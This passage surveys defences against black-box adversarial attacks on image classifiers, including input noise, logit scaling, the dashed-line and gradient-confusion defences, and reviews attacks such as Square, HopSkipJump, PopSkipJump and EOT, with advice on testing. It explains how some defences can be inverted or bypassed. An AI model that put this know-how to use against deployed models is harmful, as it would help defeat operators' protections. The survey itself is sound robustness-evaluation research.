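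On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Dashtbani and colleagues raised Square's success rate against the sine version from 45.80% to 74.88% by switching after 5 failures, and to 81.42% by switching after 10. The mean number of queries rose from 115 to 2,946, which is why a test with 100 queries missed the weakness. They used intervals of width 4, which may be easier to escape than the original 6, but Fu and colleagues found the same problem with the original width. On RegNet-Y, an ImageNet network, the tactic with 2,500 queries cut accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5% for the sine version and from 79.9% to 17.5% for the linear one.

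The deterministic sine rule showed no clear advantage over random scaling. On the same ResNet-18, attackers who averaged repeated answers succeeded on at most 76% of images against random scaling, slightly below the Pendulum attack's success rate against the sine rule.

### A dashed line instead of a curve

Fu and colleagues argue that any smooth curve has stretches where the attacker can follow a reliable slope. Their Dashed Line Defense therefore makes the returned margin jump between two lines. For a true margin L in an interval that starts at b, the two possible answers are

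upper line: b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)

lower line: b + hτ − h(L − b)

A smaller true margin gives a smaller returned margin on the upper line and a larger one on the lower line. The defence cuts each interval into narrow strips and assigns them alternately to the two lines. In the experiments, τ = 6, h = 0.3 and each strip is 0.12 wide.

| True margin | Line | Returned margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | upper | 4.67 |
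| 4.0 | lower | 0.60 |
| 3.9 | upper | 4.53 |
| 3.8 | lower | 0.66 |
| 3.7 | upper | 4.39 |

An attacker who moves the true margin from 4.1 to 4.0 sees a large improvement and keeps the change. After that, 3.9, 3.8 and 3.7 all look worse. The only returned margins below 0.60 in this interval come from true margins between 4 and 6, so the search drifts away from the decision boundary. Switching to maximisation doesn't help, because the highest values on the upper line are also near 6.

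The paper proves that an ordinary search that starts from a margin of at least 6 and takes small steps has a very small chance of success, even with unlimited queries. If each step changes the true margin by less than 0.5 and half the strips are on each line, that chance is at most 0.5¹¹, or about 0.05%. In the experiments, standard Square still fooled a WideResNet on 27.7% of images, but it begins with large changes, and some images probably start with margins below 6.

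The proof covers a version that chooses between the two lines at random for each query. Fu and colleagues use that version only for analysis, because an attacker who has seen both values can minimise the larger one as usual. They estimate that seeing both takes five queries on average when the two lines are equally likely. The correct average is three, because each query after the first has an even chance of showing the other value, so the random version is even easier to bypass than they say.

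### Four tactics on ImageNet

Fu and colleagues tested the defences with four versions of Square, using 2,500 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. "Explore" accepts a worse candidate half the time. "Annealing" accepts worse candidates less and less often as the attack proceeds. The table shows accuracy under attack on 1,000 pictures that each network classified correctly before the attack.

| Network | Tactic | No defence | RND, ν = 0.02 | Sine | Linear | Dashed line |
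|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| | explore | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| | annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| | reverse | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| RegNet-Y | standard | 3.1% | 53.8% | 61.7% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
| | explore | 32.4% | 56.3% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| | annealing | 61.5% | 58.4% | 62.6% | 68.5% | 66.3% |
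| | reverse | 6.9% | 58.2% | 41.5% | 17.5% | 77.7% |
| MaxViT-T | standard | 15.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 91.9% | 91.0% |
| | explore | 56.7% | 73.6% | 78.7% | 89.6% | 84.2% |
| | annealing | 78.0% | 76.1% | 77.3% | 82.2% | 81.4% |
| | reverse | 39.1% | 76.3% | 56.3% | 40.6% | 90.9% |

If the attacker uses the most effective of the four tactics against each defence, the dashed-line defence keeps 60.9%, 66.3% and 81.4% accuracy on the three networks. RND keeps 53.1%, 53.8% and 73.0%, which is better than either the sine or the linear rule. None of the four tactics averages repeated answers, though, so the comparison leaves out the attack that works best against RND.

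The dashed line's lowest results all come from annealing, a weak attack that leaves an undefended WideResNet with 58.1% accuracy, compared with 1.6% under the standard attack. At the starting temperature of 25, the attacker accepts a change that raises the returned margin by 4 about 85% of the time, so the scores have little effect on the early search. The dashed line adds only 2.8 percentage points to the WideResNet's accuracy under annealing.

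Fu and colleagues call the result a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. This holds only for the tactics and defences in the table. An attacker who finds a way to use the scores could do much better than annealing.

### Can an attacker undo the dashed line?

An attacker can use the formulas to recover the true margin. The upper and lower lines never overlap, so each returned margin corresponds to exactly one true margin. With τ = 6 and h = 0.3, returned margins between 0 and 1.8 come from the lower line and those between 1.8 and 6 come from the upper one. An attacker who sees 0.60 calculates (1.8 − 0.60)/0.3 = 4.0, and one who sees 4.53 calculates (4.53 − 1.8)/0.7 = 3.9. Neither calculation needs an extra query or any knowledge of where the strips lie.

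The same approach works when the linear rule is applied exactly, but the optimisation step in Chen and colleagues' defence makes the returned margin only approximate. It doesn't work on the sine rule, because most returned margins could come from any of three true margins.

Even if an operator keeps τ and h secret, they stay the same for every query, so an attacker could collect answers for a series of gradually changing images and test different values offline. The right pair should make the recovered margin change smoothly across the series. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which concerns defences against copying a model, argues that tests should assume attackers can process collected answers with no extra effort, and that ignoring such processing can overstate robustness.

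Even an attacker who doesn't know the settings could adapt the trick that defeats the random version. The attacker would send several slightly altered copies of an image, rather than repeating the same one, so that their true margins fall in different strips. The largest returned margin would probably come from the upper line, where a lower margin really is better for the attacker. The strips are narrow, so small alterations may be enough.

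The implementation also leaks information because it changes only the top class's logit. The difference between the second and third classes' logits stays exact, so an attacker can tell whether a change helped the runner-up against the third class. Fu and colleagues tested none of these attacks, so it is unknown how much accuracy they would remove. But the inversion is simple algebra, and the model should be almost undefended against an attacker who knows the settings.

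### Steering the search with the model's own gradient

Gradient Confusion Defense, by Javeri and colleagues, doesn't apply one formula to every margin. It uses the model's response to each image to choose misleading scores. If f is the true margin between the top two scores and f̃ is the returned margin, the defence tries to minimise

∇f(x) · ∇f̃(x)

while keeping the returned scores within an ℓ1 distance of 0.5 from the true ones. When this product is negative, a step straight down the returned margin raises the true margin. For each query, the defence

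1. runs the model and computes the Jacobian, which records how strongly each logit responds to each pixel value;
2. calculates how the returned margin would have to depend on each logit to oppose the true gradient;
3. uses a numerical solver to find scores that come close to this target within the distance limit;
4. rescales the scores to add up to 1 and restores the original top label if it has changed.

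The calculation assumes that the defended logits change with the pixels as the original ones do, which is only an approximation. On ImageNet, the solver adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores to save time.

Javeri and colleagues point out that averaging reduces the variance from random noise but not the bias from a fixed distortion. The sine rule also adds bias, but they argue that it misleads the attacker only in places, while their distortion lasts throughout the attack. Over 100 steps of Square on ten CIFAR-10 images, their defence kept the attacker's apparent direction about 25 to 28 degrees from the true one on average. Under the sine rule, the angle soon settled at about 8 to 10 degrees.

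Their theorem on random search gives a lower limit on the attacker's error rate, which is more useful to a defender than the upper limits for RND. For very small steps, the chance of a wrong sign is at least the angle between the true and apparent gradients divided by 180 degrees. An angle of 27 degrees therefore gives a minimum of about 15%, half the error rate of RND when ν = μ. An attacker who followed the apparent gradient at that angle would still make 89% as much progress per step as one who followed the true gradient.

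Such a small angle doesn't explain how well the defence works. With 1,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the defence cut Square's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%, compared with 43.4% for the sine rule and 47.3% for random scaling. The successful attacks took only 11 queries on average, so the search achieved almost nothing after the first few queries. The solver may return very different scores for neighbouring images, which would disrupt comparisons more than the measured angles suggest.

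### Two informed attacks

Javeri and colleagues then attacked three defences on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet vision transformer, with two modified versions of Square, one that averaged ten answers per point and one that used the Pendulum tactic. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Averaging | Pendulum | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine rule | 21.94% | 40.53% | 40.53% |
| Random scaling | 36.19% | 23.55% | 36.19% |
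| Gradient confusion | 24.04% | 30.12% | 30.12% |

Gradient confusion has the lowest worst-case attack success rate in this table, but its margin over random scaling is probably smaller than it looks. In the main experiments on the same network, ordinary Square succeeded on 33.83% of images against gradient confusion under the ℓ∞ budget. The adaptive table doesn't state its norm, but if it is also ℓ∞, neither informed attack succeeded as often as ordinary Square. The worst case would then be at least 33.83%, only 2.4 points below random scaling's. With 1,000 images, that difference could be chance.

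The attacks were also a poor test of gradient confusion. Averaging can't help against a deterministic rule and leaves fewer queries for the search. The Pendulum attack exploits the valleys and peaks of the sine curve, which gradient confusion doesn't have. If the limit of 1,000 queries from the main experiments applied here too, the Pendulum attack had far fewer than the 2,946 queries it needed on average in Dashtbani and colleagues' test. Nobody has published an attack designed for gradient confusion.

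### Distorted scores and extra computation

Gradient confusion changes the scores more than the other defences do. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the average ℓ1 distance from the true scores was 0.58, compared with 0.33 for random scaling and 0.28 for the sine rule. At a distance of 0.58, a top score of 0.90 could come back as 0.61. The average exceeds the defence's limit of 0.5, probably because the defence rescales the scores and corrects the label after the solver has applied that limit.

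The mapping shown by the dashed line can also distort confidence badly. With two classes, a true margin of 4.0 corresponds to a top score of 98%, but the defence returns a margin of 0.60, which corresponds to 65%. For an almost identical image with a true margin of 3.9, the returned top score is 99%. Fu and colleagues don't report a calibration error. Larger values of τ strengthen the defence but allow more distortion, and they recommend them only when exact scores matter less.

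The three methods also differ in how much work they add to each query:

| Defence | Extra work per query | Needs the weights? | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashed line | one formula | no | "negligible", no measurement |
| Linear rule, 20 steps | optimising the logits | no | from 1.016 to 1.034 ms per image |
| Linear rule, 100 steps | optimising the logits | no | from 1.016 to 1.163 ms per image |
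| Gradient confusion | Jacobian and solver | yes | about 15% longer |

Chen and colleagues timed their defence over 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. The full 100 steps added 14% (0.15 milliseconds) to the running time, while 20 steps added only 2% and gave almost the same accuracy after 100 queries of the Square attack (79.3% instead of 81.4%). Such a short delay for 100 steps is plausible only if the card processed many images together, so a service that answers one image at a time could see a much longer one.

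The 15% figure for gradient confusion is harder to accept because, even without computing the full Jacobian, the defence must send derivatives backwards and then forwards through the network. That should at least double the computation of a single ordinary pass. Javeri and colleagues don't say what hardware or baseline they used, so an operator should measure the delay before relying on their figure. The defence also can't be used on a model whose weights are unavailable.

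## Does the randomness help against attackers who do not use the scores?

Distorting the scores has no effect on an attacker who never looks at them. Some attackers use only the predicted label, while others build their images on a different model or compute gradients from the target's own weights.

### Following the boundary with labels alone

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, describe a label-only attack that works its way along the boundary between the right class and the wrong ones. The attacker

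1. mixes the original image with random noise until the model gets it wrong;
2. runs a binary search between this image and the original, repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the boundary;
3. moves the resulting image slightly in 100 random directions (more in later rounds), adds up the directions that give a wrong label and subtracts those that give the right one;
4. steps in the combined direction, which leads away from the boundary into the wrong class, and returns to the binary search.

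Each round should bring the image closer to the original. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the median ℓ2 distance was 0.56 after 1,000 queries and 0.21 after 5,000. The older Boundary attack, which tries random moves and discards those that lose the wrong label, still had a median distance of 2.34 after 5,000 queries.

One wrong label sends the binary search into the half without the boundary, and the search does not recheck earlier labels. At HopSkipJump's settings, a search on an MNIST digit takes about 15 queries. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, it has a 54% chance of at least one error.

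*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) measured the damage on MNIST by replacing a share of the labels with random wrong ones. The table shows the median perturbation, as an ℓ2 distance divided by the square root of the number of pixels. The paper's own attack, also called PopSkipJump, allows for noise.

| Labels changed | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three answers | PopSkipJump |
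|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

RND's errors are different, because its labels are reliable far from the boundary and close to random on it. The early steps of a binary search therefore usually go the right way. RND probably does more damage to the third step of the attack, because HopSkipJump's trial moves are tiny. At an ℓ2 distance of 1 from a CIFAR-10 original, each move is 1/3,072 long, while RND's noise at ν = 0.02 is about 1.1 long.

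For a point on a flat boundary, the chance that noise reverses a label is (1/π) · arctan(ν/μ), where μ is the size of the trial move per pixel value. The formula has no √2 because each label involves only one noise draw. Here that chance is 49.99%, and the attacker needs about 12 million times as many directions as without noise, a factor of 1 + (ν/μ)².

### Matching the number of queries to the noise

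PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with a statistical one. It assumes that the chance of getting the true label changes along the line between the two images as

ε + (1 − 2ε) · sigmoid(s · (x − z))

Here x is the position on the line, z is the boundary, s is how sharply the chance changes at z, and ε is the rate of random errors even far from the boundary. The attack starts by treating all possible values of z, s and ε as equally likely. It queries the point whose label should reveal most about them, updates its estimates and repeats. It stops when another query would save less than one query in the next step.

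The attacker then uses these estimates to calculate how many random directions will give as accurate a gradient as HopSkipJump would get without noise. If labels are wrong at random with probability ε, the number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.23 at a 5% error rate and 1.56 at 10%.

PopSkipJump also uses much longer trial moves, about 1,700 times longer than HopSkipJump's on CIFAR-10. In the RND example above, this raises μ to 0.01 and lowers the error rate to 35%, so the attacker needs only five times as many directions as without noise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that longer moves hardly affected HopSkipJump on noise-free networks. The longer moves also dramatically improved a version that takes a majority vote over repeated queries, although PopSkipJump still needed far fewer queries. As with score-based attacks on RND, the attacker should lengthen the moves before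 resorting to repeated queries.

They tested the attack on 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four kinds of randomness:

- Gaussian noise on the input, with one pass per query, as in RND;
- random cropping and resizing;
- dropout, which switches off random features;
- labels drawn at random according to the scores.

After 32 rounds, PopSkipJump's perturbations against the randomised network were about as small as HopSkipJump's against the same network without randomness, even at the highest noise levels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that these defences offer "almost no extra robustness" to label-only attacks.

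That conclusion is about the size of the perturbation, and the attack could use as many queries as it needed. At high noise levels it could need a million queries for one image, a hundred times the usual limit in tests of RND. The defence can therefore still help if the operator can limit or detect queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) calls label-only attacks the most realistic threat, but points out that they can require tens of thousands of very similar queries, which a detector can look for.

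### Attacks that expect consistent labels

RND looks much more effective in published tests against label-only attacks. Qin and colleagues ran four such attacks under an ℓ∞ budget, on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet and on Inception v3 for ImageNet. The table shows the share of attack attempts that failed.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: no defence | CIFAR-10: ν = 0.01 | CIFAR-10: ν = 0.02 | ImageNet: no defence | ImageNet: ν = 0.01 | ImageNet: ν = 0.02 |
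|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT, step 0.01 | 2.8% | 92.9% | 93.5% | 17.4% | 91.2% | 97.6% |
| HopSkipJump | 0.2% | 59.3% | 62.3% | 15.0% | 79.1% | 87.9% |
| SignFlip | 0% | 36.0% | 54.0% | 10.5% | 75.6% | 86.4% |
| RayS | 0% | 6.0% | 21.0% | 6.7% | 28.4% | 32.6% |

These four attacks weren't designed for noisy labels. Qin and colleagues adjusted only Sign-OPT, which estimates how the distance to the boundary changes with direction. Making its step ten times larger lowered its failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 93.5% to 92.1%. The results show that RND disrupts ordinary label-only attacks, but they don't contradict the PopSkipJump tests.

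RayS did best without any adjustment. It gives every pixel value a direction, up or down, and looks for the combination that reaches the boundary with the smallest change. At each step it flips the direction of a whole block of values and checks whether the model still gets the image wrong at the current best distance. It measures the new distance with a binary search only if the model does. Flipping large blocks produces large trial changes, which probably explains why noise harms RayS less than it harms HopSkipJump.

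Hiding the scores would add only moderate protection to RND. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet at ν = 0.02, RayS, which does not use the scores, succeeded on 79% of images with a mean of 866 queries. In Qin and colleagues' main comparison, NES, which does use the scores, succeeded on 95% with a mean of 843 queries.

Fine-tuning on noisy images helped more. With RND-GF at ν = 0.05, the attack failure rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 56.4% for RayS and above 95% for HopSkipJump and SignFlip.

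*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* reports similar gains for noise inside the network. Under SignFlip, feature noise raised accuracy from 6.4% to 76.5% on a CIFAR-10 VGG-19 and from 20.5% to 82.5% on a ResNet-50. Input noise did better on both models, reaching 86.0% and 85.5% respectively, whereas feature noise had its clearest advantage against score-based attacks on VGG-19. RayS was again the stronger attack. The paper's tests with repeated queries covered only score-based attacks.

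Byun and colleagues tested a label-only attacker who allows for noise. They ran HopSkipJump on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 with noise of 0.01 and an ℓ2 budget of 1, repeating each query several times and taking the most common label. Without a defence, the ordinary attack succeeded on 89.2% of images with 10,000 queries.

| Total queries | Success without repeats | Success with a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% (5 repeats) |
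| 100,000 | 30.1% | 34.9% (10 repeats) |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% (20 repeats) |

Byun and colleagues emphasise that repeating queries is a poor use of a small query budget. With 10,000 queries, five repeats lowered the attack's success rate from 22.7% to 18.2%. But by 200,000 queries, voting over the repeats succeeded much more often than not repeating, and its advantage was still growing.

They also found that noise changed the label on 19% of the attacker's queries without voting and on 41% with twenty repeats, and took this as further evidence that the defence is hard to evade. It may mean the opposite, because noise changes the label half the time for an image exactly on the boundary, so the rate should rise as an attacker gets better at finding the boundary. The attack also appears to have kept HopSkipJump's tiny trial moves, and longer ones might have made it much stronger.

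### Defences that never change the label

Random Logit Scaling and the deterministic defences that reshape the margin always return the original label, so to a label-only attacker the defended model is identical to the undefended one. The experiments on feature noise included the margin-reshaping defence by Chen, Huang and colleagues. Under the SignFlip attack, accuracy on VGG-19 was 5.7% with that defence and 6.4% without it, and accuracy on ResNet-50 was 20.4% with it and 20.5% without it.

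Attackers who can do without the scores limit the protection that such defences can offer. Against random scaling with the wider range, the best of Dashtbani and colleagues' unmodified score-based attacks succeeded on 73% of CIFAR-10 images and 57% of ImageNet images. In Qin and colleagues' tests without a defence, RayS, which doesn't use the scores, succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image with a mean of 686 queries, and on 93.3% of ImageNet images with a mean of 1,322. The networks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an attacker facing random scaling would probably do better to ignore the scores.

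The same applies to the dashed-line and gradient-confusion defences. An attacker still needs more queries against them than Square needs on an undefended model, but the increase is from dozens to hundreds or about a thousand.

Label-only attacks are also improving. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose the starting direction from the image's mix of coarse and fine detail, which takes no queries. They then flip blocks that follow the pattern of that direction, whereas RayS uses blocks of equal size. They report higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks, especially with few queries. Blacklight, a defence that looks for suspiciously similar queries, detected none of their attacks.

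Label-preserving defences cannot mislead an attacker who sees only labels, because their noise never changes an honest user's label. RND and feature noise have an advantage against these attackers because their noise can change labels, which also lowers their clean accuracy.

### Images built on another model

A transfer attacker finishes the image before sending it to the target, so the target's noise can't misdirect the search and can only change the final answer. By the formula for wrong labels on clean images, an image only 0.04 beyond a flat boundary still fools the target 98% of the time at ν = 0.02.

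The noise can also help the attacker. An image just short of the boundary would always fail on the undefended model, but may succeed against RND if the attacker keeps resubmitting it.

Neither Qin and colleagues nor the paper on feature noise tested transfer attacks. Byun and colleagues say they don't expect small noise to stop such attacks. They tested a hybrid called the Subspace attack, which queries the target but takes its search directions from the gradients of two other networks, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34. Noise alone could not effectively stop it.

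Adding noise of 0.01 to an adversarially trained model reduced the attack's success rate with 20,000 queries from 100% to 42.4%. Excluding images that the model already got wrong before the attack, the rate with noise was 16.4%.

Much of that protection may come from the training. *RobustBlack* (2024) compares black-box attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust one, without relying on noise. The transfer attack LGV fooled the ordinary network on 90.1% of images and the robust one on 1.3%. An operator worried about transfer attacks should therefore consider robust training before adding noise.

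### Attackers who have the weights

Byun and colleagues accept that noise as small as theirs can't stop a white-box attacker, but other researchers hoped larger random changes to the image would.

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) resize each image by a random amount and then add random padding around it. An adversarial pattern designed for one position may not work in another. In one test, they placed a 330-pixel-wide image inside a 331-pixel frame, which allows only four positions. The attacker prepared images using three of these positions together. Xie and colleagues concluded that even a one-pixel change in padding could make an attack less effective.

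An attacker who knows the defence can prepare for all the positions. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, did this by applying expectation over transformation to gradients. If t is a random transformation, the attacker uses the fact that

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

The gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker draws several transformations, computes a gradient for each and uses their average to update the image. The resulting image fools the model under most of the transformations, so the attacker doesn't need to predict the next draw.

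An attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 reduced the accuracy of random resizing and padding on ImageNet to 0%. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven depended on gradients being missing, random or otherwise unusable. They broke six of these completely and one partially.

Gao and colleagues later found that attackers often don't need to average gradients over many random draws. They repeated published attacks on five defences with one draw per step, usually with smaller steps and sometimes with more steps. The attacks still succeeded on at least 96.1% of images. For random resizing and padding, the published attack computed 30,000 gradients per image (1,000 steps of 30 draws). An attack using 200 steps with one draw each also succeeded every time.

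An attack that takes many small steps already averages over the randomness. In a separate test with random rotations of up to 90 degrees in either direction, Gao and colleagues allowed 50 gradient computations per image. Fifty steps with one random rotation each worked as well as ten steps with five each, and both reached 100% success for untargeted attacks. They found that averaging several draws per step helped only when the randomness was much stronger.

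A defence that fails against white-box attackers can still disrupt ordinary query attacks. In Byun and colleagues' ImageNet tests, random resizing and padding cut HopSkipJump's success rate from 99.6% to 16.0% with 20,000 queries. However, they tested the standard version of HopSkipJump, and PopSkipJump's results suggest that an attack designed for noisy responses would do better.

### Does a model have to choose between tolerating noise and resisting attacks?

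Besides running the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, Gao and colleagues prove that, in a simple case, training a model to tolerate randomness weakens the defence. This case can be checked with numbers.

Each input is a single number, normally distributed around +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier predicts the class from the input's sign. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1, and retraining moves the classifier's threshold to correct for that shift. The table uses the paper's formulas, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can move each input by 0.5.

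| Classifier | Right before the attack | Right after the attack | Share of right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Noise, not retrained | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Noise, retrained | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Noise, retrained, vote over many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

Noise lowers the share of all inputs that the model gets right under attack, and retraining raises it (third column). Gao and colleagues define robustness by the measure in the last column. By that measure, noise appears to help, because it makes the model fail on many vulnerable inputs before the attack begins, and those inputs are then not counted. Retraining removes part of this apparent gain, and voting removes the rest.

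The third column matters more to an operator, and there this example shows no conflict between tolerating noise and resisting attacks. The attacker in the example also knows which way to push each input, so it does not need a search that the noise could disrupt. The proof therefore has little bearing on query attacks on RND.

### The case for mixing classifiers

Game theory offers a more general argument for randomness. Pinot and colleagues argued in 2020 that a defender who chooses at random among several classifiers (a mixed strategy) can do better than one who always uses the same classifier, even against a strong attacker.

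Suppose classifiers A and B both label an image correctly. One small perturbation fools A, another fools B, and no allowed perturbation fools both. If the defender always uses the same classifier, the attacker can send the perturbation that fools it and always succeed. If the defender picks A or B with equal probability for each query, either perturbation works only half the time. Even an attacker who knows the weights of both classifiers can't do better.

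The argument holds only if the attacker must choose a perturbation before the defender draws a classifier. It also concerns only the average result of a single submission. An attacker who can send the same image five times and needs only one wrong label will succeed about 97% of the time.

The example also doesn't show that randomness is necessary. Because no perturbation fools both A and B, at least one of them is right at every point the attacker can reach. A third, deterministic classifier that agreed with whichever was right would be right at all of those points. Mixing helps when the defender has A and B but doesn't know how to train such a classifier.

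This argument gives little support to RND because RND's random draws produce nearly identical classifiers. At ν = 0.02, an image only 0.06 beyond a flat boundary fools 99.9% of them, so a perturbation that works against one draw will usually work against the rest. Separately trained networks differ more and are better candidates for mixing, but the defender must train and store each one. They also often make the same mistakes, which is why transfer attacks succeed, so the defender would have to train them specifically to fail on different perturbations.

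## How should such a defence be tested?

Published attack success rates against the same defence can differ by more than 30 percentage points. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the Square attack beat RND at ν = 0.01 on 57% to 90% of images, depending on the test. The query limit explains part of the difference. The rest comes from choices that are often left unexplained in papers, such as which images to include and what to count as a success.

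### What the attacker knows and sees

A tester should first state what the attacker knows. An informed attacker facing a randomised defence knows the scheme and its settings, such as the noise size or the range of the scaling factor, but not the individual random draws. Keeping the settings secret adds little, because an attacker may be able to estimate them from the answers. A deterministic defence has no draws to hide, so the tester should assume the attacker knows the whole rule.

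The tester must also specify whether the service returns logits, full-precision scores, rounded scores, the top few scores or only a label, because this can decide the outcome. For example, an attacker who sees full-precision scores can usually cancel the random factor in Random Logit Scaling when the factor stays below 10, but one who sees scores rounded to six decimal places rarely can.

Dashtbani and colleagues clearly state that their attacker knows how the defence works but not the scaling factor, may send the same input repeatedly, and is limited only to 10,000 queries. The only adaptive attack they ran on their own defence was averaging repeated answers, but such a capable attacker could do much more.

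### What counts as a success?

Qin and colleagues count an attack as successful as soon as the attacker sees a margin below zero. This is safe for an undefended model, which would give the image the same wrong label again. With a random defence, the noise alone may have caused the wrong label.

Suppose noise gives an unmodified image the wrong label on 2% of queries. If an attack sends 200 queries without making any progress, the probability of at least one wrong label is still 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. A test that counts a single wrong label as a success will then usually record one, even though the image still gets the wrong label on only 2% of queries.

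*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* instead judges success by the mean output over many draws, so an isolated wrong label does not count as a success. The paper describes this as fooling the model on the majority of queries, but the two criteria can give different results. With two classes, suppose the true class scores 0.55 on 60% of draws and 0.10 on the rest. Its mean score is 0.37, so the attack counts as a success, even though most queries return the right label.

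A more direct test is to send the final image another 100 times and record the share of wrong labels. Each query must use a new random draw, because the attack may have stopped on one unlucky draw that produced a wrong label. In the 2% example, about two of the 100 labels would be wrong.

The attack also should not stop at the first wrong label, because that label may come from a lucky draw. If it stops there, the final image will often fail the check, even though a longer search could have found a reliable adversarial example. The attacker should therefore repeat the query on each promising image a few times, resume the search if the image fails, and count the extra queries against the budget.

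Both rates are worth reporting, since some attackers need only one wrong label. A control run helps to interpret the first-error rate. The tester sends each untouched image as many times as the attack would query the model, and counts the images that get at least one wrong label. Only successes beyond that number are evidence that the search worked.

The definition also affects comparisons between defences. RND can produce lucky errors, but random scaling and the deterministic score defences can't, because they never change a label. In a CIFAR-10 test by Javeri and colleagues, the BruSLe attack succeeded on 79.78% of images without a defence and 82.9% with RND. Lucky errors could explain the increase, though a difference of about three points could also be due to chance.

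The first-error rule may also make an attack that averages answers look weaker than one that doesn't, even when the averaging attack produces better adversarial examples. This is because most lucky errors disappear if the attacker checks the margin only after averaging ten answers.

### Query counts that leave out the failures

With Random Logit Scaling at its widest range, the Square attack succeeded on 48.52% of ImageNet images, after a mean of 13.76 queries. On the undefended network, it succeeded on every image, after a mean of 74.16 queries. These means exclude failed attacks, and nearly all the successes against the defence came early, so comparing the means alone would make the attack seem five times faster with the defence.

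If each failed attack counts as 10,000 queries, the mean for the defended network rises to about 5,155. Even this is too low, because the failed attacks would have needed more than 10,000 queries to succeed. The median over successful attacks is also too low, because it excludes the failures. The median over all images is more informative, and it exceeds 10,000 here because fewer than half the attacks succeeded.

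A graph of the success rate against the number of queries avoids the problem and lets readers compare papers with different limits, but every point must use the same set of images. Dashtbani and colleagues report that Square's success rate against the wider range of random scaling was 44.5% with limits of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 queries, and 46.17% with 10,000. The mean number of queries rose from 57.22 to 89.83 when the limit increased from 5,000 to 10,000.

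These figures can't all describe one run on the same 1,000 images, because the 17 or so extra successes would then have taken about 960 queries each, when each must have needed more than 5,000. The figures do fit if the last rate covers only the 965 or so images that the network classified correctly before the attack. The real increase would then be about two images. The same correction reduces RND's increase between 5,000 and 10,000 queries from 4.6 points to about 1.5.

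Dashtbani and colleagues argue that a defence is robust if the attack's success rate rises only slightly as the query budget grows, because a defence that merely delayed the attack would eventually fail. But the success rate can also level off because a misleading score has left the attack stuck. When the attacker averaged 25 answers per point, the success rate against the same defence was 75.73%.

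### Choosing and adapting the attacks

*BlackboxBench* is a good place to start. It includes 30 transfer attacks as well as the query attacks, and reports 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. Using the same code removes one source of disagreement between papers. Dashtbani and colleagues took the code for five of their six attacks from *BlackboxBench*.

Fu and colleagues tested only Square, because the 2025 version of the benchmark identifies it as the strongest score-based attack. In their early tests, Bandit and SignHunter were too weak to give useful results. But the strongest attack in a benchmark may not be the strongest against a particular defence. When random scaling with the wider range was used to defend a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Square succeeded on 43% of images and NES on 73%. A reasonable minimum test would include one attack that estimates gradients, one that uses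 random search, one label-only attack that allows for noise, and one transfer attack.

Standard attacks are still not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the original papers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Some strategies worked on several defences, but none would have beaten them all. They conclude that testers can't automate adaptive attacks and must tune them to each defence. Tuning an attack to random scaling means looking for a quantity that doesn't depend on the scaling factor, while tuning one to a fixed formula means trying to invert it.

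The tester should then vary four things:

- **The attack step.** One alternative value is not enough. With feature noise on a CIFAR-10 VGG-19, raising Square's patch setting from 0.05 to 0.1 increased accuracy under attack from 61.0% to 65.8%, but raising it to 0.3 reduced accuracy to 54.9%. Someone who tried only 0.1 would have concluded that larger patches don't help.
- **The number of repeats.** This includes combining repeats with larger steps.
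- **The acceptance rule.** Fu and colleagues chose the settings of their modified rules to favour the attacker.
- **The budgets.** The tester should vary the query limit and the perturbation limit separately from the attack's own settings. In the feature-noise experiments, a larger step for SignHunter also meant a larger perturbation budget. Accuracy fell from 43.2% to 7.9% as the budget doubled, but part of that drop comes from letting the attacker change the image more.

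Tuning should use different images from the final test. This applies to the defender too, because a noise level chosen for its results on the test images will look better than it is.

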